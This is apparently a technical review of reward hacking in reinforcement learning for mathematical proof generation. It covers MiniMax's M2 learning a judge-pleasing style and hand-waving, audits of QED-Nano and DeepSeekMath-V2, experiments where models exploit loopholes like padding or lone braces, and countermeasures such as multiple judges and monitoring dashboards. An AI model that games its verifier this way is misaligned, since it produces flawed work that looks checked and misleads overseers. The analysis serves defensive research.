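MiniMax encountered the best-documented case of a proof generator exploiting its verifier while developing M2, the predecessor of M3. A single judge model scored each proof against a rubric. The training metrics kept rising, and the run at first looked successful.

MiniMax later compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer that had no influence on the reward. It also examined how the proofs had changed:

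| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs scored 0.7 or more in training but 0.3 or less by the independent scorer | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Numbered step headings and "Verification" sections also spread until they appeared in 70–80% of outputs. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned the style its judge scored more highly, without really improving at mathematics.

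The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% is clear evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't measure what share of the rewarded proofs were wrong, because both percentages are shares of all samples. If the training judge gave high scores to 40% of the proofs late in training, a fifth of those were bad. If it gave high scores to only 10%, four-fifths were. MiniMax's post doesn't report what share of proofs received high scores, who or what the independent scorer was, or how accurate it was.

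MiniMax describes four patterns in M2's proofs, one of which was that they grew longer. A longer proof is more likely to mention what a rubric requires, and it can persuade a judge that it is thorough. The model's hidden reasoning also grew longer.

The model also copied the format of reference solutions and rubrics, using fixed headings, verification sections and final-answer sections. A "Verification" section makes a proof look checked, even if the section only repeats the claim.

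The third pattern, hand-waving, damaged the mathematics most directly. At the hardest step, the model wrote "it can be shown" or "after simplification" and stated the result it needed. For example, a proof that 6 divides n³ − n could factor the expression, point out that one of the factors is even, and then write "it can be shown that the product is also divisible by 3". This justifies divisibility by 2, the easier half of the argument, but only asserts divisibility by 3. MiniMax found that people easily caught such gaps but that a single judge sometimes gave the proofs high scores. A judge looking for the rubric's claims will find them all, because the proof omits only the reason for one of them.

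Finally, the model shifted toward the style that its particular judge scored higher. The change in how proofs open is probably an example, since "We are given" is mathematically no better than "To prove".

The case is convincing because disagreement with the independent scorer nearly tripled while the proofs' style was changing. Longer proofs and clearer headings are not faults in themselves, and some of M2's extra text may have filled real gaps.

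### Why fixed tests missed the drift

MiniMax found that a judge could look accurate enough on a fixed set of proofs and still fail as a reward. A fixed judge can become less reliable as the generator's proofs change, and retesting it on the old proofs would not show the decline.

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of flawed proofs written in one style and 10% of those written in another. If 90% of the flawed test proofs are in the first style, the measured false-accept rate is 2.8%. Once training has moved 90% of the generator's flawed proofs to the second style, the actual rate is 9.2%, although the test would still report 2.8%. (These numbers are invented, but the shift in style is about as large as the change in M2's openings.)

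The change was also gradual. Each version of the model wrote proofs only slightly different from the previous version's, so no sudden jump drew attention. MiniMax describes reward hacking as a slow shift in the model's output that has to be tracked throughout training.

### What a manual check of QED-Nano found

Qu and colleagues looked for reward hacking in QED-Nano and found no clear evidence of it. An experienced team member graded two of its proofs for each of 14 problems, one by the model alone and one from a search in which it wrote, checked and revised many drafts. The team member then compared these grades with those of Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in the team's benchmark tests.

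Gemini and the evaluator agreed on most problems, though Gemini's scores were sometimes a little high. For example, Gemini gave 6 out of 7 to a proof that missed some of the solutions, while the evaluator gave it 4.

The two scores differed greatly on only one problem. Problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a circle, and the search produced a long coordinate calculation. Gemini gave this proof 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof uses the letter D for a point, then for a sum of two squares, and later treats D² as equal to that sum. It contains another wrong formula and skips major calculations, in one place calling the omitted simplification "straightforward (though lengthy)".

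Qu and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the problem. Their view is reasonable for this proof, but a judge can reward hand-waving even when it isn't deliberate, and the skipped calculations closely resemble the "after simplification" pattern in M2. If a training judge had scored this proof as Gemini did, training would have made such proofs more common.

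Another proof from the search contained a subtler error. It applied a standard inequality for convex functions to arctanh, which is not convex on the interval in question. The argument for convexity used the first derivative of arctanh, mislabeled as the second. Because the first derivative is positive everywhere on that interval, the argument appeared to work. The evaluator gave the proof 0 and remarked that the verifier should have caught the mistake. Qu and colleagues report only one large disagreement with Gemini, so this remark probably refers to the model's own checks during the search.

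The audit is reassuring, but it has a significant gap. QED-Nano's training reward came from GPT-OSS-20B, while the evaluator compared grades only with Gemini. A habit that earned undeserved reward from GPT-OSS-20B would show up as a disagreement only if Gemini overgraded it too. The evaluator also wasn't fully independent of the judge, because one geometry proof was so long and complicated that the evaluator trusted the judge's verdict that it was correct. QED-Nano's geometry proofs tend strongly toward heavy computation, so it often writes the kind of proof in which a bluff would be hardest to find.

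Better evidence that training improved the mathematics comes from a separate set of olympiad problems with final answers, on which QED-Nano's score rose from 57.5% after imitation training to 67.5% after reinforcement learning. A persuasive style can't make a wrong final answer correct, so at least part of what the model learned was mathematical.

### What DeepSeek discloses

Shao and colleagues report that the verifier invented faults and that the generator falsely claimed its proofs were correct, but they describe no case in which the generator exploited the verifier. They also don't give the measurements that would reveal one: a false-accept rate, a comparison between the training reward and an outside judge, and whether the proofs became longer or more uniform.

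On 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese national contest, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. As in the test with 32 threads, DeepSeek's own final verifier scored the proofs. Exploiting the verifier would also have raised DeepSeekMath-V2's scores, so this comparison could not have detected it.

The contest proofs that mathematicians marked are much stronger evidence, and they rule out that the generator learned only style. But these were the best proofs from an extensive search, so they don't show how often the verifier wrongly accepted ordinary proofs during training.

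### When the truth is known exactly

Proof training has no perfect grader, so nobody can say exactly how much of a rise in reward comes from better proofs. Several 2026 experiments avoid this problem by using simpler tasks, where a program can check whether an answer is correct and the researchers choose the verifier's flaw.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training raises p, and it lowers correctness at the same time whenever

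$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the reward improves but the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 35%.

According to the analysis, q might grow for two reasons. First, accepted errors contribute to training in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, rewarding correct responses can accidentally promote accepted errors. Suppose that correct proofs have more step headings than rejected ones, and that wrong proofs the verifier accepts have even more. Rewarding correct proofs then encourages headings, which also moves the generator toward those wrong proofs.

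In a simple simulation, both reward and correctness improved when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong at the start, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. An early rise in correctness is therefore not reliable evidence that it will keep rising.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but 2.2% of them were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct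 the updates, 95.2% of the test answers were correct.

These figures show how bad exploitation can become, but not how likely it is. The prompts supplied the cheat, and 30% of the model's earlier fine-tuning examples demonstrated it. Such a large and simple flaw in a proof verifier would be hard to overlook.

Moya and colleagues also proved a more general result in the same paper, and it carries over better. Nobody can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even with every response, reward and gradient, because the record would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct. This is why MiniMax's independent scorer was so important. The longer proofs and new openings were visible in the training record, but only someone who already doubted that such changes improve a proof would find them suspicious.

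### Padding, noise and a harmless judge

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared several kinds of flawed verifier on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and the model had to cite the ones that determined the decision. A program could identify exactly which features mattered, so it could give every explanation a true score for citing them and leaving out the rest.

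The true score on unfamiliar rules was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table gives the score after 150 training steps with each reward, averaged where there were two runs.

| What the training reward measured | Final true score |
|---|---|
| The true score itself | 0.871 |
| A language model's reading of which features the explanation cited | 0.865 |
| The true score, with random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.821 |
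| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the needed features were cited, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| The true score, with random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.663 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.653 |

The last reward has a loophole because citing more features never makes them less sufficient. The model exploited this in both runs. By the end, it cited about eight features on average, and one typical explanation cited eight when only three mattered. In the first run, the flawed verifier scored the final explanations at 0.940, although their true score had fallen to 0.667. The reward with no penalty for extra features led to the same padding.

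A rubric that awards points for each expected step and never deducts any has the same weakness, which may be why M2's proofs grew so long. QED-Nano's marking schemes also list deductions and claims that earn no points, which may have protected it. But monitoring length would not have caught the padding in this experiment, because the explanations shrank from about 65 words to under 60 during training even as they cited more features.

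When the reward checked only the decision, the model was nearly always right, so every output in a group usually got the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Frequent random errors also did harm, so the earlier calculation about random mistakes is only partly reassuring. Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low, for the same amount of misranking. They also cite an experiment on school arithmetic in which random false rejects did more harm than random false accepts. False accepts seem to be most dangerous when they follow a pattern that the generator can learn.

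The language-model judge did no measurable harm. It rarely preferred the worse of two explanations, and GRPO depends mainly on such rankings. This is weak evidence about judges of long proofs, because it comes from a single run in which the judge's task was fairly simple.

In ten further runs with other models and settings, the sufficiency reward always left the model with a lower true score than exact training did. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and it exceeded twice the standard error in seven runs. One model that had shown no clear damage began to exploit the reward after more preliminary training, with nothing else changed. A more capable generator may therefore exploit a flaw that a weaker one did not find.

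### Which loopholes a generator finds

A generator can exploit a loophole only if it sometimes finds it by chance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this idea to predict reward hacking before training began. They studied judges that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept absurd responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

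For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated its exposure, which is the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times f$$

A pattern's exposure is N × p̂ × f, where N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is how often the model produces the pattern, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses but is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner.

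The model produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it didn't exploit any of them in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with some of the patterns mixed in, at rates unrelated to how often the judges accepted them. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, and the model exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two.

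*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a model began to exploit a specially trained verifier after about 450 training iterations, but didn't exploit the untrained model from which that verifier was made. Tests by Lyu and colleagues help to explain the difference. Training the verifier raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted a lone brace from 13% to 63%. A test made up of ordinary answers would therefore have favoured the verifier that the model learned to exploit.

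Blocking one loophole didn't stop the model from exploiting the judge. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the model exploited a different pattern, the same one as before. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited, and it found another with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

The exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model originally answered about 17% correctly, compared with 76% on easy ones. When ordinary attempts usually fail, an accepted trick may be the only rewarded response in its group. Such a trick's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Olympiad proofs are at the hard end of this range, at least early in training.

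The specific tricks won't carry over, since a verifier that reads a whole proof is unlikely to accept a lone brace. The model was also small, and the researchers had to plant the patterns. Planting may be unnecessary with proof generators, because hand-waving is already common in their proofs. If 5% of a generator's proofs skipped the hard step and the verifier passed 30% of those, a batch of 256 proofs would contain about four that were rewarded despite the gap. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the model never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.9, although the threshold for a large proof generator could be quite different. A laboratory could measure both rates before training by having mathematicians mark which of a few thousand sample proofs skip the hard step, then counting how many of those the verifier accepts.

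## Reward designs that resist exploitation

After M2, MiniMax changed its main requirement for a reward from the judge's average accuracy to a low rate of false accepts, even if that meant rejecting more sound proofs in M3. A check on M2 suggests why. When MiniMax had a second judge grade 30 proofs that had received full marks from the training judge, it called five correct, 15 partly correct and 10 incorrect.

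While M3 was learning to write proofs, each proof went through four layers of checks, which stayed fixed throughout this training.

### Rules that come before any judge

The first layer is ordinary code that, without calling a judge, gives a 0 to empty proofs, unfinished reasoning, looping boilerplate and anything over a length limit. MiniMax presents these rules partly as a response to the growing length of M2's proofs. But those proofs had reached only about 10,000 characters, which a sound olympiad proof can need, so a limit that allowed proofs of that length would stop only extreme padding.

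The rules probably help more against degenerate outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one of them, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing. A one-line check would have blocked empty submissions, although the model might then have found another exploit.

Li and colleagues clean SU-01's outputs for a similar reason. Before DeepSeekMath-V2 judges a proof, their system checks for leaked chat-formatting markers, unmatched markers around the hidden reasoning, and severe repetition, and replaces any output that has these faults with a harmless fallback answer. Otherwise, a stray marker might cause the judge to misidentify where the proof ends and its instructions begin. The system also discards sound proofs that contain such formatting errors. Neither team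 reports training with and without these rules, so the case for them rests on the designers' judgement.

### Rewriting every proof

In the second layer, an outside model puts each remaining proof into a common format, removing stock openings, step headings and "Verification" sections. M2 had learned to copy these features, but they cannot raise a proof's reward if the judges don't see them.

But the rewriting can also change the mathematics. The rewriter may repair a gap without reporting it, as an AI translating a proof into Lean might. The judges would then correctly pass the new version, and training would reward the generator for a proof that had a gap.

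Rewriting can also damage a sound proof. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number that divides n³ − n for every integer n. A solution might put the case n = 2, where the expression equals 6, under the heading "Verification". Deleting that section would remove the proof that no larger number works. MiniMax doesn't report how often its rewriter does either.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a safeguard against damage from rewriting a proof. When a verifier objects to the rewritten proof, another model compares the rewrite with the original, and may dismiss the objection only by quoting a passage from the original that supplies the missing reasoning. This doesn't catch gaps that the rewriter has filled, because the verifier no longer sees them. MiniMax could catch these repairs by letting one of its judges read the original proof, though that judge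 would then be exposed to the original's style again.

### Three judges and the lowest score

Three judges then score the rewritten proof in parallel. Two use a marking scheme derived from a reference solution, and the third looks for errors unaided. MiniMax intends this layer to catch hand-waving like M2's. The judges use two models, which makes it harder for the generator to learn one judge's biases. However, at least two of the judges must share a model, so they probably miss many of the same errors.

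The fourth layer takes the lowest of the three scores as the reward. This can reverse the ranking of two proofs (the scores are invented):

| Proof | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks complete but skips the hard step | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Incomplete, but every step is justified | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

If these were the only proofs in a group, rewarding the mean would give the hand-waving proof an advantage of +1, and rewarding the minimum would give it −1.

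Suppose that each of three judges passes 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and that their errors are independent. A proof would then pass all three judges 73% of the time if it were sound and 0.8% of the time if it were flawed. If only 2% of the generator's proofs were sound, the share of flawed proofs among those rewarded would fall from 92% with one judge to 35% with three. Real judges share errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

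The harshest judge can still be wrong. MiniMax publishes four of M2's overrated proofs with the second judge's objections, and two of those objections contain false refutations.

One of the proofs is for Problem 5 of the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks whether a huge number of coins can end up in the last of six boxes. The proof correctly concludes that they can. The judge's argument that this is impossible requires 2⁵ to equal −1 modulo 2011, but 2⁵ is 32. The other proof correctly claims that 9 can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with whole numbers x and y above 1. The judge's counterexample is (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but that fraction equals 8.

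Both proofs deserved low marks anyway, because they asserted their main steps without proving them. But MiniMax's commentary repeats both false refutations, and the count of five correct proofs in 30 may be too low because it came from the same kind of outside judging. This judge may not be one of M3's three. Still, any judge that produces false refutations will sometimes produce one for a sound proof, and when the reward is the minimum of the judges' scores, a single false refutation is enough to give that proof a low reward.

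MiniMax reports no experiment that removes a layer, so each layer's contribution is unknown. Experts confirmed that all nine of M3's contest solutions that received full marks were correct. But those solutions were selected through a long search, so their correctness doesn't show how often the reward accepted flawed proofs during training.

### Ignoring groups with similar scores

Like GRPO, MiniMax's training method divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can magnify noise. If four proofs score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct proof in a group of four would get, even though the 0.02 difference may be noise.

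MiniMax therefore uses a group only if the standard deviation σ of its rewards exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\sigma_R > \tau$$

It doesn't disclose the threshold or test training without the filter. The filter doesn't protect against a clear false accept. If one flawed proof gets 1 and three others get 0, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the group probably stays.

### Nine warning signs

MiniMax also built a dashboard to detect exploitation that gets past the reward. It tracks nine signals:

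- the gap between training and evaluation scores
- an abnormal split of the scores into two clusters
- the difference in scores between proof problems and other problems
- the length of the visible proofs and the hidden reasoning
- the spread of fixed templates
- the spread of stock openings
- how often the hidden reasoning corrects itself with words such as "Wait"
- phrases typical of hand-waving
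- an overall hacking score

Most of these signals describe habits that M2 had already shown, so they might not change if a generator learned to misapply a plausible theorem. Exploitation can also leave the gap between training and evaluation scores unchanged, because MiniMax describes using the same judge for both. If that judge overrates hand-waving, it will inflate both scores. Comparing the scores with an independent scorer's, as MiniMax did for M2, is a better test. MiniMax illustrates the dashboard with M2's data, so it isn't clear whether the dashboard gave any early warning during M3's training.

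### Restraining the generator instead

Another option is to keep the judge unchanged and restrict how the generator learns, usually with a KL penalty that reduces the reward as the generator's outputs drift from those of a reference model. A judge is more likely to be reliable on familiar outputs, but the penalty also limits what the generator can learn.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, tested an alternative. Their method maximises

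$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where J is the average reward, θ the generator's weights and γ the strength of the penalty. A large gradient ∇J means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on steep peaks. Extra brackets might raise a wrong answer's score from 1 to 5, for example, without making it any less wrong.

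They trained small Qwen models on school arithmetic problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Restriction | 0.5B model, trained with judge | 1.5B model, trained with judge | 1.5B model, trained with exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
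| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

With no restriction, a model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Both penalties limited the damage, and the gradient penalty worked better. But the larger model still did worse when trained with the judge and the gradient penalty than when trained with an exact check and no penalty. Unlike MiniMax's layers, these methods have been compared directly, though the results for the larger model appear to come from single runs.

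The gradient also grew as exploitation began, so its size might be a useful tenth signal for a dashboard. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour an exploit whose reward is flat. Hand-waving might be such an exploit, because a judge that accepts "it can be shown" probably accepts many similar phrases. Their experiments didn't include proofs.

### Why accept more false rejects?

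MiniMax argues for strictness on the grounds that training reproduces what it rewards. If a flawed proof gets a high score, it becomes an example for later proofs, whereas a sound proof with a low score is usually one lost candidate among many. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that build a solution step by step. When the verifier accepts a wrong step, later steps may rely on it, but the system can request another step if a correct one is rejected.

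*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for random errors. In its analysis of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on

$$J = \text{share of correct responses accepted} - \text{share of wrong responses accepted}$$

This J is unrelated to the average reward above. As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it. Ten extra percentage points of false accepts then slow learning as much as ten extra points of false rejects. By this measure, the three judges in the earlier example are barely better than one judge, since J rises only from 0.70 to 0.72.

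In practice, random false accepts often do slightly more harm than random false rejects. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with a clean reward scored 48.4. Adding 10% false rejects lowered the score to 47.8, and adding 10% false accepts lowered it to 46.8. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in code generation, but in a school arithmetic experiment that Arunkumar and colleagues cite, false rejects did more harm. Differences this small wouldn't justify a reward that uses so many resources.

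The case for strictness is much stronger when errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using verifiers with deliberately chosen faults. One verifier rejected correct answers in a certain layout. The model stopped using that layout and eventually became about as accurate as it would have been with a perfect verifier.

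Another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", so the model learned to write code-like text with a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Egashira and colleagues stress that such a collapse can happen even when false accepts are very rare at first. A third verifier, which accepted near misses, was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Progress stalled because nearly every attempt earned full reward.

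Gupta and Joshi add that the model didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time, because ordinary attempts earned more reward. This supports using several judges, since a trick that fools one of them will earn reward less often. But on hard problems, where ordinary attempts rarely succeed, such a trick may still earn more.

### What strictness costs

False rejects can cluster on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose a generator makes a group of eight attempts at a problem that it solves 5% of the time. At least one attempt will be sound in 34% of groups. If the verifier rejects half of all sound proofs, at least one sound proof will pass in 18% of groups. At the rejection rate of NVIDIA's competition panel, the figure is about 7%. MiniMax's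 partial marks reduce this loss because they can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones in a group without a complete proof.

*TinyV* (2025) found that false rejects severely slowed training on problems with final answers. It adds a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. This suits a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. With proofs, rechecking every rejected attempt would bring back many of the false accepts that the minimum is meant to remove.

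Being as strict as possible can also mean rejecting many correct proofs to avoid a few false accepts. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some classes of verifier, allowing one more false accept can eliminate an arbitrarily large number of false rejects. Their theorem doesn't establish the best balance for proofs, and MiniMax doesn't report trying a less extreme rule, such as taking the median score.

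The checks also take time, because each proof that passes the first layer needs a rewrite and three judgements. MiniMax says that its outside verifier takes seconds to tens of seconds per proof and that the pipeline noticeably slows training.

A strict reward may also discourage unusual proofs. In the arithmetic experiment, false rejects did little lasting harm because the model could switch to another layout. A proof generator may similarly abandon a sound method that its judges tend to reject. Suppose each of three judges independently passes 95% of standard proofs but only 70% of equally sound unusual ones. All three would pass 86% of the standard proofs and 34% of the unusual ones. Marking schemes based on one reference solution could widen this gap. According to *Rate or Fate?*, GRPO tends to settle on one of several correct approaches even without such a bias, so a modest preference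 among the judges could determine which approach the generator keeps.

M3's proofs are consistent with this concern. On three fairly routine olympiad problems, its solutions were correct but relied heavily on exhaustive case analysis and missed the essential structure. MiniMax attributes this to the reward, which favours the argument easiest to defend. This explanation is plausible, but MiniMax doesn't compare M3 with a model trained on the mean score.

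### Keeping the judge fixed or retraining it

MiniMax put substantial resources into a fixed reward, whereas Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier between rounds. With a fixed reward, rising scores can't result from the judges becoming more lenient. But if all the judges miss a flaw, the generator can exploit it for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong one's. MiniMax's reference solutions should slow this decline, but they restrict training to problems that somebody has already solved.

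DeepSeek's verifier needs no reference solutions, and retraining can teach it to recognise new kinds of error. But any flaw that its automatic labels miss carries over into the next round. The verifier also stays fixed during each round, and Shao and colleagues describe neither a rewriting step nor a panel of outside judges, so an exploit based on style could spread until the next retraining. Retraining might also create new loopholes, as when extra training made one verifier more likely to accept a lone brace.

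Balcan and colleagues offer some theoretical support for retraining the verifier. A verifier's mistakes can lead a generator to outputs that were almost absent from the verifier's original training data. The paper proves that learning from these outputs can greatly reduce false accepts compared with learning only from earlier expert examples. But the result assumes reliable feedback on where each new solution first goes wrong, which DeepSeek's automatic labels don't guarantee.

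A laboratory could combine the two strategies by retraining its verifier between rounds and having a panel like MiniMax's check a sample of the proofs labelled correct. Most proofs would then need only one judge during training, and the panel could catch some of the errors that the verifier would otherwise learn to accept.

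## Searching for proofs with the trained verifier

After training, these systems attempt new problems with their weights fixed. The verifier's scores determine which proofs to keep and when to stop searching, and its critiques guide repairs.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, showed that such a search can work even without a trained verifier. They prompted an ordinary model to write a solution, list its faults and correct them, and accepted the result only if it passed five checks. Part of the benefit came from the additional reasoning tokens that repeated calls provided, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 per call and almost always used them all on its first attempt.

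### DeepSeek's search

Shao and colleagues use one model, their final proof generator, for both writing and checking:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and then 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in all.
2. The system ranks the proofs by average score and selects the best 64.
3. It picks eight critiques of each selected proof at random, giving priority to those that report a fault.
4. The model reads each proof with one of its critiques and writes a revised proof. This adds up to 512 proofs to the pool.
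5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, but stops if any proof passes all 64 checks.

The priority in step 3 matters when faults are hard to see. If five of 64 critiques identify a gap, a random selection of eight would exclude all five about half the time. With the priority, all five are used to guide revisions.

Invented faults get the same priority as real ones. Shao and colleagues don't describe any meta-verification during the search. Huang and Yang's method has an optional step that reviews the list of faults and deletes mistaken ones.

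### MaxProof's search

MiniMax starts with 32 proofs. Its M3 model checks each proof four times and gives it the lowest of the four scores. The model also summarises each proof's approach and main problem.

In each round, the system picks four high-scoring proofs, skipping any that share a long opening passage with another. It revises each in two ways at once. In a "patch", it repairs the listed errors and keeps the rest, while in a "rewrite", it takes the errors as a sign that the approach may be stuck and tries a different one. Both prompts include the summaries of the other proofs.

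MiniMax's records include successes for both patching and rewriting. On Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, patches filled in an induction step that had not been fully justified. On Problem 4, the best score stayed at 6 out of 7 for most of the search, until a rewrite introduced a different combinatorial argument.

The search stops when two proofs have perfect scores, or after ten rounds. The four highest-scoring proofs then enter a knockout tournament, in which the model compares two proofs at a time and the majority of three votes decides each match.

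MiniMax says that some of the largest gains came from instructing the verifier to separate what a proof states from what the verifier has worked out itself. The instruction is meant to stop the verifier from filling in the gaps in an unfinished argument and then giving it full marks.

MiniMax's published verifier prompt also has a slot for a reference solution, although MiniMax describes the verifier as receiving only the problem and the proof during the search. MiniMax doesn't explain what fills the slot on contest problems. Checking a proof would be much easier with a reference solution than without one, so what fills the slot affects how far the results apply to unsolved problems.

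### NVIDIA's search

Moshkov and colleagues begin by generating 384 proofs. Each of their three checkpoints (the general Nemotron model and the two specialists trained from it) writes 16 proofs for each of eight prompts. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for a counterexample.

Each of the two specialists then judges every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. A judgement that ends without a readable score doesn't count, so a proof needs 16 readable scores to be accepted.

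If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, each with up to eight critiques, and has every checkpoint generate four revisions. This produces 192 new proofs per round, for at most eight rounds in total.

Once a checkpoint has produced an accepted proof, the system stops requesting proofs from it, but the others continue until the round ends. This can produce up to three finalists. All three checkpoints score each finalist 16 times on the Olympiad's 7-point scale, with a different prompt from the one used in the search. The system selects the finalist with the highest average over its 48 scores and breaks ties in favor of the shorter proof.

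### What the searches cost

The settings imply these upper limits, assuming that DeepSeek checks every revised proof 64 times:

| System | Proofs per problem | Checks per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 8,256 | 528,384 |
| MaxProof | 112 | 448 |
| NVIDIA | 1,728 | 27,648 |

The last column leaves out final selection, which adds at most nine comparisons for MaxProof and 144 scores for NVIDIA. Neither Shao and colleagues nor MiniMax report the total tokens or computing time for their searches. NVIDIA does, for its run at the 2026 Olympiad:

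| Problem | Tokens until the submitted proof | Total tokens | GPU-hours until the submitted proof | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 106 million | 641 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 312 million | 650 million | 613 | 1,246 |
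| All | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system used about 70% of its tokens after it already had the proofs it would submit. Nearly half of those tokens went to finishing rounds for the four problems on which it had accepted a proof, and the rest went to Problems 3 and 6, where it kept searching until the contest ended.

Search also takes many tokens with small models. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes the search method used with QED-Nano. The model repeatedly merges randomly chosen proofs into new ones, then compares proofs in pairs until one remains, without giving any proof an absolute score. This raised QED-Nano's score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9% but used about 22 times as many tokens. Qu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek's search, which used fewer tokens but scored lower.

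### How search selects for convincing mistakes

A search can exploit a verifier without changing any weights. Suppose the generator can't solve a problem, and each flawed proof it writes has a 0.1% chance of passing every check. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N proofs passes is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

The chance that at least one wrong proof passes every check is about 6% for 64 proofs and over 99.9% for 8,256, so a full-length search would almost certainly end with such a proof.

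Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of N outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking in this setting as the point beyond which more selection keeps raising the measured score but lowers the true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows in experiments that true quality rises and then falls as N grows.

A verifier's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger, because the search returns only the top-ranked proofs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) argues that errors among the highest-scoring outputs determine whether hacking is possible.

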